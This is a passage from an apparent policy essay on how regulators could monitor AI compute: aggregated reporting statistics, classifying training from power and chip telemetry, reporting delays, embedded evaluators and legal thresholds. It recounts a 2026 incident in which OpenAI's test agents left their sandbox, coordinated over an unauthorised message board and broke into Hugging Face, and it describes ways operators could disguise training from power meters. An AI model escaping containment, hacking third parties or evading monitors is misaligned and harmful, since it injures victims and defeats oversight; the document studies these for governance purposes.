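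Organisations with a few servers of their own fall between the laptop and the data centre. A $200,000 cluster can serve a whole company, and a country could contain thousands of them without any appearing in a cloud operator's records. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that governments would have to expand their monitoring capacity drastically or regulate something other than compute, such as data or algorithms. A statistical office could estimate totals more cheaply than by metering every cluster if it surveyed a sample of companies about the AI they run in-house. The survey would give a rough figure for private inference, which nobody has at present, but it would not find users who had a reason to hide.

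## What a regulator can infer from aggregated figures

Nearly all the figures in the proposals so far are totals, such as chip-hours per customer, tokens per account, and operations per site. Adding records together saves work and protects privacy, but it discards information that later analysis cannot recover.

Suppose a model provider reports that its 10,000 deployments used 10,000 units of compute in a month. Each may have used one unit, or one may have used 9,000 and the rest shared the remainder. The regulator has one equation with 10,000 unknowns. If the provider reported totals for 100 groups instead, 9,900 unknowns would still be free. The compute accounting that Baker and colleagues describe has the same problem, because a false breakdown can still add up to the measured total.

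Without further assumptions, a regulator can use a total to set some bounds on the compute used by individual deployments. If 10,000 deployments used 10,000 units in total, none used more than 10,000 units, and at least one used one unit or more. Such bounds can rule out a large training run by a small cloud customer, but they are too loose to help with a provider that has thousands of deployments.

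To estimate each deployment's compute use from the total, the regulator has to assume something about how use varies. It might assume that each deployment's share is the same as last month, or that its use fluctuates around a steady average. The accuracy of the estimates depends on that assumption, which the regulator can't test with the total alone.

### Finding one deployment in a total

Suppose each of the 10,000 deployments uses one unit a month on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that they vary independently. Their ups and downs partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum grows only with the square root of their number:

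standard deviation of the total = 0.5 × √10,000 = 50 units.

A total between 9,900 and 10,100 is unremarkable because it is within two standard deviations of the average. One deployment would have to grow by about 100 units, to roughly a hundred times its normal use, to raise the expected total to 10,100. Even then, the total would exceed 10,100 only about half the time, because the combined use of the other deployments is as likely to be below average as above it. If the regulator compared each month with the one before, the growth needed would be about 140 units, because both figures vary randomly.

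Smaller groups make the search easier. In a group of 100 deployments the standard deviation is 0.5 × √100 = 5 units, so growth of about 10 units is enough. But the regulator now examines 100 figures a month. If they follow a bell curve, each has a 2.3% chance of exceeding two standard deviations on the high side, so chance alone raises about two false alarms a month:

| Deployments per group | Figures to examine | Growth needed to stand out | False alarms a month |
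|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 units | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 32 units | 0.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 units | 2 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3 units | 23 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 unit | 230 |

The regulator can improve the figures in one column at the expense of those in the other. With groups of 100, raising the alarm threshold from 10 units to 16 would reduce chance alarms to about one a year.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that deployments vary independently. A 5% rise in demand across all of them would add 500 units to the total, or ten standard deviations. The total would rise by the same amount if five deployments each grew by 100 units. If one deployment grew by 100 units in the same month as the general rise, it would account for a sixth of the change, and the regulator could not detect it from the total. A 5% monthly rise is not unusual for AI services. The ChatGPT user numbers given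 earlier imply average growth of 7% to 11% a month from 2023 to June 2026.

Group totals also help when compute use is growing across all deployments, because the regulator can compare the groups. If 99 groups rise by about 5 units and one rises by 25, the last one stands out. This works only if ordinary growth is similar across groups. Deployments at accountancy firms may all get busier before a tax deadline while those at retailers don't, so a group made up of accountants would raise a false alarm every year. Assigning deployments to groups at random avoids this problem, but then the totals don't show how use differs between industries.

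Real deployments also differ greatly in size. Suppose the provider has ten more deployments that each use 500 units on average, with a standard deviation of 250. These ten use a third of the compute but cause nearly all of the variation in the total, raising its standard deviation from 50 units to about 790. A small deployment would now have to grow by almost 1,600 units to be noticeable in the total.

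### Summaries that keep more information

A list of the largest users addresses this last problem. If the provider reports the ten big deployments one by one, the regulator can watch each of them, and the standard deviation of the remaining total falls back to 50. The list also puts an upper bound on the size of every other deployment, because any deployment missing from it must be smaller than the smallest one on it. Choosing the list's length means setting a reporting threshold. At any practical length, the list would omit most deployments, and a fast-growing new deployment would appear only once it was already large.

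A regulator could estimate how common each use is by asking for full details of 100 randomly chosen deployments, including the customer, the model and the purpose. If 30 of the 100 did customer service, the true share among all 10,000 would probably be between 21% and 39%. A sample of 1,000 with the same share would narrow the range to between 27% and 33%. Sampling also answers part of Hayek's objection, because officials can question 100 companies about what they do, though they could never question 10,000.

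But a sample of 100 includes any particular deployment only 1% of the time, so it is a poor way to find a single offender. The regulator is more likely to find large users if it samples units of compute instead of deployments. If it traced 300 randomly chosen chip-hours to the deployments that used them, it would have about a 95% chance of finding any deployment responsible for 1% of the total.

Measures of concentration summarize the whole distribution in one figure. Economists often square each user's share of the total and add up the squares. In the original example, with 10,000 small deployments, this index is normally about 0.000125. If one deployment grew by 100 units, the index would rise by nearly 80%, to about 0.00022, while the total would rise by only 1%. Growth of about 10 units would be enough to stand out, the same as with 100 group totals. A 5% rise in everyone's demand would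 leave the index unchanged, because the shares would stay the same.

It seems odd that regulators would ask for a total but not this index, which would take the provider one more line of arithmetic. But the index has two weaknesses. It shows that someone's usage has grown but not whose, and large users dominate it. With the ten 500-unit deployments included, the squares of all the monthly figures add up to more than 3 million, and a small deployment that grew by 10 units would add only about 120. The index would work best if the provider listed the largest users separately and calculated it for the rest.

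### Noise added for privacy

A statistical office could add random noise to the figures it publishes, so that a small group's total doesn't reveal one member's use. The same amount of noise hides growth in a small group far more than in a large one. Suppose the office adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 units to every figure. For the total of all 10,000 deployments, the growth needed to stand out rises only from 100 units to 102. For groups of 100 it rises from 10 to 22, and for groups of ten from 3 to 20. The growth needed never falls below 20 units, however finely the office divides the deployments, so very small groups bring more false alarms and make growth only slightly easier to detect.

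Differential privacy, the formal version of this method, is stricter. It scales the noise to the most one contributor could add to the figure, an amount the office usually caps. With a cap of 10 units and a common choice of privacy setting, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 14 units. A deployment that used 101 units would count as 10, which is less than that standard deviation. The method is designed to stop readers from learning about any one contributor, so a regulator can't use its results to find one.

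The regulator could receive exact figures in confidence and publish noisy ones, but the privacy risk would then move to its own files. Publishing every month also weakens the protection unless the regulator increases the noise, because noise drawn afresh each month averages out. Over 12 months, noise of 10 units in each monthly figure shrinks to about 3 in the yearly average.

### Recovering the kind of work from signals

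If a report contains only total chip-hours, a regulator might still learn what the chips were doing from their power draw, temperature or network traffic. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) is the source of the 95% accuracy that supporters of workload classification often cite, but that figure does not measure how well a regulator could do this.

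Weiss and colleagues tried to identify which of 26 kinds of neural network a job was running. They used a dataset of 3,430 labelled jobs on Nvidia V100 chips from *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022). Ansari, in his review of hardware mechanisms, describes the result as 95% accuracy in identifying AI training. But every job in the dataset was AI training, so the experiment did not test whether training could be distinguished from inference or non-AI work. The test may also have been too easy, because many jobs ran on several chips and Weiss and colleagues seem to have divided the chips' records at random, which would put records of the same job in both the training data and the test data.

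Three papers from 2026 address what a regulator can infer from aggregated figures. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of the chip's built-in counters once a second during 1,404 runs, some of which interleaved training with inference to disguise it. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. When it had learned from eight chip models and was tested on a ninth, it was at least 99% accurate, whichever model was left out. However, the counters are trustworthy only if the operator can't alter the readings, which Rahman and Tajdari say would require new security features in the hardware.

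In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a probe clamped around the power cable of one H200 instead of the counters. They separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. Training was recognisable mainly by a brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's weights, a step limited by memory speed. When they mixed small weight updates into a stream of inference, a classifier not trained on this tactic detected it only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised this to at least 98%. The method requires a probe on every monitored chip.

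A single meter for a whole data centre would be much cheaper. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested the idea on simulated power data. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute and then pause to exchange results in unison, about once a second. This makes the site's power draw rise and fall regularly, while inference makes it vary irregularly. A program that tracked the regular cycle as its frequency changed detected at least 96% of runs within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

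| Test | Data | What it told apart | Accuracy | Hardware | Mixed workloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | 3,430 jobs | 26 kinds of neural network | Over 95% | V100 | No |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs | Training from all other work | 98.2% | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight chips at once | Some |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 recordings | Training, inference and non-AI work | 97% | One H200 | Only in tests of evasion |
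| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power data | A site with a large training run from one with inference | At least 96% detected | None | Yes |

The 2026 tests cover fairly current chips, including Nvidia's B200, but not its newer Vera Rubin systems or Google's and Amazon's own chips. The real measurements used at most eight chips at once, far fewer than a frontier training run. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that researchers mostly create their own labelled data, using more uniform software than real customers would, and this is still true of the later experiments.

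Kimpson and colleagues found that adding up the power of many chips did little to hinder the detection of training runs, because the regular power fluctuations of a single run reinforce one another. In one set of tests, the detection program found every run, even when the run's share of the load was as little as 20%. Averaging over time was far more damaging. When the meter reported one-second averages instead of instantaneous readings, detection fell to about a third.

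Monthly electricity bills and hourly readings don't show the regular power swings of training, but they do offer some weaker clues. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) compares training at hourly resolution to a large, fairly steady industrial load, and describes inference as varying randomly. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres, in which training left only about 3% of the power allowance unused at its peaks, compared with about 21% for inference. But these clues describe sites that do mostly one kind of work. An operator that ran batches of inference overnight would also draw steady power, and Kimpson and colleagues note that such batches can even produce regular power swings like those of training.

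An operator could deliberately hide the regular power fluctuations that training steps produce. In the simulations, the best method was to vary the amount of work in each step, and 13% of such runs escaped detection for a whole day. In a small experiment, training this way took 93% more compute to reach the same result. Batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the fluctuations without slowing training, and a data centre might install them to benefit the grid. The meter would then have to go between the batteries and the chips.

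### What the error rates mean for totals

When training is rare, most of a classifier's alarms can be false. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier catches 98.9% of training and wrongly flags 3.06% of other work, but more than half of their runs were training. Suppose a cloud company applied the classifier to 10,000 workloads, of which only 100 were training. It would catch 99 of them and wrongly flag about 300 others, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Heim and colleagues had this kind of problem in mind when they suggested that even a 5% error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator.

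The same classifier would estimate fairly well how a large stock of compute divides between training and inference. If the true share of training were 50%, the classifier would report about 51%, because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. If the true share were 1%, it would report 4%, though a regulator that knew the error rates could correct for them. Workload classification may therefore be more useful for improving national statistics than for catching a secret training run, which is what most of its supporters want it for.

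### Reinforcement learning

All of these methods assume that training and inference are different activities, but in reinforcement learning a model generates many answers while it trains. In a training run like the one in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a classifier that judged each chip correctly would label about 80% of the chips as inference and 20% as training. If the chips did equal amounts of work, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would appear in the regulator's totals as 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training and a large increase in inference.

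None of the three 2026 tests lists reinforcement learning among its training workloads. The facility meter might still detect the chips that update the model, since it could find runs that made up a fifth of the load. But the program searches for a pattern that repeats between roughly once every three seconds and twice a second. In reinforcement learning, an update can wait minutes for the slowest attempts to finish, so the program may miss it.

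A better classifier would not entirely solve this, because the difference may not be physical. A chip that generates a solution to a maths problem does the same work whether the answer goes to a student or to a training program. A provider may also save its answers to customers and train on them a month later, in which case the label would depend on something that had not yet happened. Network traffic helps somewhat, since Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to exchange little data with the outside world, whereas a chatbot has to send its answers to users. But a developer's safety tests and internal tools also exchange little data with the outside world.

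Heim and colleagues put reinforcement learning in a separate category called enhancement, which they describe as refining a trained model with a smaller dataset. Keeping it separate still seems sensible, though the category can no longer be a minor one. The developer would have to declare how much compute it used for enhancement, because a regulator can't determine this from the chips' signals.

### Which summary answers which question

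The four questions from the beginning (how much compute exists, who controls it, what kind of work it does and which deployment it serves) need different summaries. The table assumes that the reports are honest and cover every large provider:

| Summary | How much? | Who controls it? | What kind of work? | Which deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single total | Compute used, which is a minimum for what exists | No | No | No |
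| Group totals | The same | If the groups are companies | If the groups are kinds of work | No, but a large change can be narrowed down to a group |
| List of largest users | Only for those listed | Yes, for the largest | Only if the list includes it | Yes, for the largest, if it lists deployments |
| Random sample | An estimate | An estimate of how control is spread | Yes, within a margin of error | Only those in the sample |
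| Concentration index | No | How concentrated control is, without names | No | No |
| Workload classification | No | No | Training or inference, except for reinforcement learning | No |

Only the list and the sample reach individual deployments, and both require the provider to keep a separate record for each one.

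## How delay limits a regulator, and the trade-off with detail

Even a separate record for every deployment describes compute that someone has already used. The reporting lag is the time between that use and when the regulator receives a figure that includes it. If the lag is long enough, a provider can start a project, finish it and return the chips to their usual work before anyone outside the company hears about it.

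### Three parts of the lag

The lag starts with the reporting period, the time that one figure covers. The company then needs time to close its books and send the report, and the regulator may need time to check the figure before acting on it.

Suppose a provider's compute use triples every year, about as fast as OpenAI's capacity grew in 2024 and 2025. The provider reports quarterly and files after one month. Its report for January to March gives an average for the quarter, which best describes mid-February. By the time the report arrives at the end of April, that average is 2.5 months old. It remains the newest figure until the end of July, when it is 5.5 months old. At this rate of growth,

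understatement = 1 − 1 ÷ 3^(age in months ÷ 12).

| Schedule | Age of the newest figure | Understates present use by |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, filed after one month | 2.5 to 5.5 months | 20% to 40% |
| The same, with three months of checking | 5.5 to 8.5 months | 40% to 54% |
| Monthly, filed after two weeks | 1 to 2 months | 9% to 17% |
| Daily, filed a day later | 1.5 to 2.5 days | Under 1% |

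The greatest age a figure reaches before the next one replaces it is

1.5 × reporting period + filing time + checking time.

Shortening the reporting period therefore helps more than filing reports sooner. If the provider kept quarterly reports but filed them after two weeks, the newest figure could still be five months old and 37% too low. If it switched to monthly reports and took a month to file each one, the newest figure would be at most 2.5 months old and about 20% too low.

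A regulator can correct for steady growth by extrapolating. In the quarterly example, it would multiply the figure by about 1.65 on the last day before the next report. The corrected figure would be 20% too high if use was actually doubling each year, and 12% too low if it was quadrupling. Both errors are tolerable for national statistics.

Extrapolation can't reveal a sudden change in how chips are used. Suppose that on 1 January the provider moves 30,000 of its 100,000 chips from serving customers to training a model, and moves them back two weeks later. At a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation, those chips perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's training threshold. The provider's total hardly changes. A quarterly breakdown by kind of work would show an average of about 4,700 extra chips in training, less than 5% of the fleet, and would arrive 15 weeks after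 the job had ended. The regulator would see the same average if 4,700 chips had trained small models all quarter. A monthly breakdown would give a much clearer signal, about 13,500 extra chips, but would arrive a month after the job had ended, still too late for anyone to intervene.

### Why detail takes time

Government statisticians face the same choice between early figures and reliable ones. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of economic growth about a month after each quarter, before all the source data has come in, and revises it as more arrives. In January 2009 it estimated that the economy had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. A month later it changed this to 6.2%, and in 2011 to 8.9%. The first figure correctly showed that the economy was shrinking while the government was deciding how to respond, but it understated the fall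 by more than half.

American employment figures combine two sources to get around this problem. A monthly survey of roughly 120,000 employers gives a quick estimate. Tax records that cover nearly all jobs take several months longer, and statisticians use them once a year to correct the survey so that its errors don't build up.

Compute reports would have similar delays. A cloud operator can total its chip-hours within days of the end of a month. To divide them among deployments, someone has to match customers across operators, trace the clients of resellers, convert each model's tokens to FLOP and find out what each deployment is for. Some of these steps depend on other companies' records, so the report can't be finished until the slowest company has supplied them.

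Errors also affect detailed figures more than totals. If a provider assigns 200 of its 10,000 deployments to the wrong industry, its overall total is still correct, and the industry totals may be nearly correct if the mistakes mostly cancel out, but the 200 individual records are wrong. To find them, an official would have to contact the customer for each deployment. At half an hour per call, 10,000 calls would take 5,000 hours, or about three years of one person's working time. A regulator can therefore rely on a total sooner than on a detailed breakdown.

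### Learning from delayed totals

One mathematical result seems to suggest that delaying and combining data does little harm. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies a player who repeatedly chooses among several options without knowing which is best. For example, a company might show each visitor one of ten adverts. Some visitors buy days later, and the company sees only each day's total sales, not which advert led to each sale.

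Each choice earns a reward between 0 and 1, which arrives after a random delay. At the end of each round, the player sees the sum of all the rewards that arrived in it. The player's regret is the expected reward lost by not choosing the best option every time:

regret = T × μ* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T),

where T is the number of rounds, μ* is the average reward of the best option, and μ₁ to μ_T are the average rewards of the options the player chose in each round.

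The algorithm plays one option many times in a row. If the run is much longer than the typical delay, most of the rewards that arrive during it belong to that option, so the player can estimate the option's average from the totals. The algorithm does this for each option, drops those that are clearly worse, and starts a new phase with longer runs. Some versions also discard observations from a period between phases, so late rewards from one phase don't distort the next.

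When the delays have a known average and a known, not too large maximum, the regret is at most a constant multiple of

√(K × T × log K) + K × average delay,

where K is the number of options. The part due to delay doesn't grow with T. With ten options and an average delay of 50 rounds, the first term is about 4,800 after a million rounds and 48,000 after a hundred million, while the second is 500 in both cases. An algorithm that knows which choice earned each reward has nearly the same bound. In simulations with two options over 250,000 rounds, the new algorithm's regret settled at a constant multiple of the regret of an algorithm with labelled rewards, so losing the labels made it worse by a fixed factor.

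This result is encouraging for learning from delayed totals under stable conditions. The proof assumes that each option's average reward never changes and that delays always follow the same pattern. A deployment, however, can change its purpose in an afternoon, and the two-week training job above would end before the player finished a run. Pike-Burke and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that delay adds a fixed amount to regret when rewards are random, but multiplies regret when an adversary chooses the rewards. A company that times its projects to avoid reports is closer to the adversarial case.

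The player also controls what to play and for how long, which is how Pike-Burke and colleagues' algorithm can recover information from the totals. They write that working out which choice earned which reward would be "hopeless" for someone who only watches, without further information. A regulator lacks the player's control, since it can hardly order a provider to serve one customer at a time so that it can read each customer's use from the total.

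### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in an environment that was supposed to have no access to the internet. The technical report that OpenAI published in August allows a fairly exact measurement of the delays:

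| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool alerts OpenAI to agents scanning its research network, and staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows after agents overload a software server, and OpenAI takes the server offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
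| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two incidents, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it announced the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The public learned about the attack five days after the break-in began and about OpenAI's role five days after that. A monthly compute report for July, filed two weeks after the month ended, would have reached a regulator in mid-August. A quarterly report, filed one month after the quarter ended, would have arrived at the end of October.

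Faster compute figures would probably not have revealed the attack either. OpenAI had planned the test, so even an accurate breakdown would have recorded the chips as running an evaluation. The evaluation was also much larger than the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

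OpenAI withheld some of the quantities from METR's published account, so any estimate of the compute used in the attack is only illustrative. If each of the 700 agents processed 100 million tokens with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, they performed about 1.4 × 10²² operations. A site with 100,000 chips, at the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, performs that many in about six minutes. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be only 4% of what the site performs in a day.

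OpenAI found the connection through other evidence. Unusual requests involving accounts on a software package server triggered the alert on 19 July. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken some of the same credentials. After comparing records, the two companies took about a day to see that they were probably investigating the same incident.

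Much of the earlier delay came from people who had the information but didn't recognise its importance. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know that the board existed or realise how much the communication between agents mattered. A faster report to a regulator might have helped if it had included these observations and the regulator had recognised their importance, but a report of total chip-hours would not have included them, however quickly it arrived.

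Later public accounts of the incident were also more accurate. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face's notice of 16 July reported access to a limited set of internal data and credentials while the company was still assessing the effects on customers. Its reconstruction of 27 July added a timeline and findings about customers' content. On 30 July the company corrected its account of which third party's software the agents had used. If Hugging Face had waited for the final version, its users would have learned of the attack two weeks later than they did.

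The independent investigation took even longer. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, far more than three people could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR estimates that the work used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The researchers did not learn until the third visit that a term they had taken for a stage in a group project was an agent's name. They published on 26 August, six weeks after the attack.

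METR has since argued for both kinds of inquiry, The Decoder reports. A narrow first investigation would establish the basic facts quickly. A slower one would let researchers interview staff, search the training data, and rerun the models to see whether they repeat the behaviour.

The Hugging Face case was one of several. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions a wave of later admissions of similar misbehaviour by AI models, including the hacking of an Australian government website. It also reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that show a loss of control, though the number alone doesn't show how serious each one was. A single agent may be enough to break into a website, so there is little reason to expect a compute total to reveal such a case.

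### Combining fast and slow reports

A regulator can use different reporting speeds for different information. Project Cybersyn, an attempt to manage Chilean industry by computer in the early 1970s, did this. As Fernández Salguero describes it, factories sent figures in near real time, a statistical program looked for exceptions, and only selected problems went to people at a higher level. He also cites historical work on the project's political, organisational and material limits, so although it shows that the design is old, it is weaker evidence that the design works.

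For compute, the fast part could be a daily total for each of the largest customers and internal projects, sent automatically by the provider's billing or scheduling system. In the earlier example, where the provider moved 30,000 chips to training, the figures would have changed the next day, and an official could have phoned to ask why while the job was still running. The list would have to be short, because tracking more figures produces more false alarms. It would also have to include internal projects, because only the provider keeps records of them.

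OpenAI's new safety monitors work on a shorter timescale. They read the agents' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the teams it calls can't rule out a real problem in another 30 minutes, it expects them to pause the work. OpenAI says these monitors would have called its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though this is its own judgement in hindsight. The monitors also need content that a compute regulator would not receive. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also show that a timely warning achieves little if the people who receive it let the work continue or resume too soon.

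Slower, audited reports would then correct the daily figures. If a provider's daily totals for a quarter added up to 5% less than its audited total, the provider would have to explain the difference. Repeated differences in the same direction would suggest a fault in the automatic system or an attempt to mislead.

The most detailed records could stay with the companies until a regulator asked for them. This protects privacy and avoids checking thousands of records that nobody will use, but it works only if the records still exist. With quarterly reports filed after one month, the report for January to March arrives on about 30 April. By then, a provider with 30-day logs like OpenAI's has deleted everything from the quarter. With monthly reports filed after two weeks, about half of the month's logs remain. The minimum retention time is therefore

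reporting period + filing time + time to make the request.

If reports are quarterly and the regulator takes a month to decide on a request, logs would have to be kept for five months. Keeping every customer's logs that long would raise the same objections as blanket data retention. With a daily alert, the regulator could order the provider to preserve only one account's records while the regulator investigates.

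The regulator also has to know whom to ask. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines AI systems that companies use only internally. A proposed US federal law would let officials request code, data and model weights, but an internal system produces no user complaints or press coverage to prompt a request. Kwon and Casper also point out that internal systems can change continuously, without the releases that mark new versions of public products. California and New York require quarterly summaries of internal use, but neither state defines which changes would require an update between summaries. A model could therefore take on a new task the day after a summary, and the change could go unreported for three months.

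### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works at an AI company could see detailed records without waiting for a report. Kwon and Casper give the example of nuclear plants, where US government inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. At an AI company, the evaluator could in principle open the system that assigns jobs to chips, ask the responsible engineer what a large job is for, and check the answer the same day.

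In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise. More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to control what they publish and have no other significant business with the company they assess.

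Anthropic began first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which seems hard to reconcile with the conditions in the letter.

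OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. According to ITPro, Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its part as a six-week on-site pilot.

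This is considerably less access than an employee has. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot "much more restrictive" than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's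 commitment.

Employees may hesitate to talk to evaluators even when the rules allow it. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it described as violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, an evaluator who depends on conversations would learn less, whichever account of the dismissals is right.

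Publication may also add delay. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the negotiations, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it does not seek approval of full reports but does remove confidential information. An evaluator might therefore notice a change within a day but need weeks to agree with the company on what to publish about it.

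None of the four tasks at OpenAI is to measure how the company divides its compute. Anthropic may offer more scope for this, because it names compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish and presents evaluators' access as the alternative. But both schemes are voluntary, and the announced evaluators are private organisations without a regulator's powers. Reuters reports that the parties have discussed barring evaluators at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That would reduce the risk of leaks, but someone would still have to combine the evaluators' findings to follow chips that move from one developer to another.

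## Where to set reporting thresholds

An evaluator inside a company can ask about any job, but a reporting law has to specify in advance which jobs must be reported. Its drafters must choose what to count, how large a count triggers a report and how often reports are due. Most AI laws so far count the operations used to train a single model, while some energy laws count a data centre's electricity use. The United States now also counts how much computing capacity certain foreign customers can use, regardless of what most of them use it for.

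### The thresholds so far

| Rule | What it counts | Trigger | Deadline | Legal status | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Operations used to train a model | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Two weeks after the developer passes the threshold or knows that it will | In force, with duties since August 2025 | Not counted, unless it produces training data |
| US Executive Order 14110, models | Operations used to train a model | More than 10²⁶ | Ongoing, with details left to the Department of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 | Not counted |
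| The same order, clusters | Peak speed of a cluster in one data centre | 10²⁰ operations per second | The same | Revoked in January 2025 | Not mentioned |
| Reports that BIS proposed in 2024 | Training operations and cluster speed | The same sizes as in the order | Every quarter, including plans for the next six months | Never final | Not counted |
| California's SB 53 | Operations used to train a model | More than 10²⁶, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Public report at release, risk summaries every three months | In force since January 2026 | Compute not counted, but the summaries cover internal use |
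| New York's RAISE Act | Operations used to train a model | The same as in California | Incident reports within 72 hours, quarterly risk summaries | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same as in California |
| US rule of November 2026 | Capacity open to customers from restricted countries | More than 12 million TPP | Licence before supply | In force since 19 November 2026 | Counted like any other use, except for some recommendation systems |

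Developers that pass one of these thresholds do not always have to report how much compute they used. EU developers must document the compute they used in training. California and New York use 10²⁶ operations only to decide which developers their laws cover, and neither state requires those developers to report how many operations they used. None of the seven thresholds requires developers to report inference compute on a recurring basis.

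The EU AI Act counts some inference as training. Its recitals include in training compute all computation meant to improve a model before release, such as generating synthetic data. In a reinforcement learning run, EU law would therefore count the work of all the chips, including those a classifier would label as inference. The legal definition can practically be applied only with the developer's own records.

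The reports that BIS proposed in 2024 dealt with delay better than most because they would have included training runs planned for the next six months, so officials could have asked about a run before it began. BIS would have sent each company questions to answer within 30 days, and it expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. Reports of planned runs depend on the company having a plan and keeping to it. The proposal also would not have covered the two-week job in the earlier example, which used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the 10²⁶ threshold.

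### The US rule of November 2026

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced US-designed AI chips as data centres there began to serve customers in China, who could not lawfully buy the chips themselves. BIS responded with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which has legal force even though the agency is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027.

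The rule requires anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States to get a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP. Katten lists the restricted places as Macau and 24 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is from a restricted place, such as the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm.

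Law firms describe the limit slightly differently. Katten applies it to the access of "a" restricted-country company, whereas WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the access of such companies, which could mean their combined access. The difference would matter to a data centre with two unrelated Chinese customers that each rent 500 H100s, because each would have access to about 7.9 million TPP but together they would have 15.8 million.

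### Twelve million TPP in chips and operations

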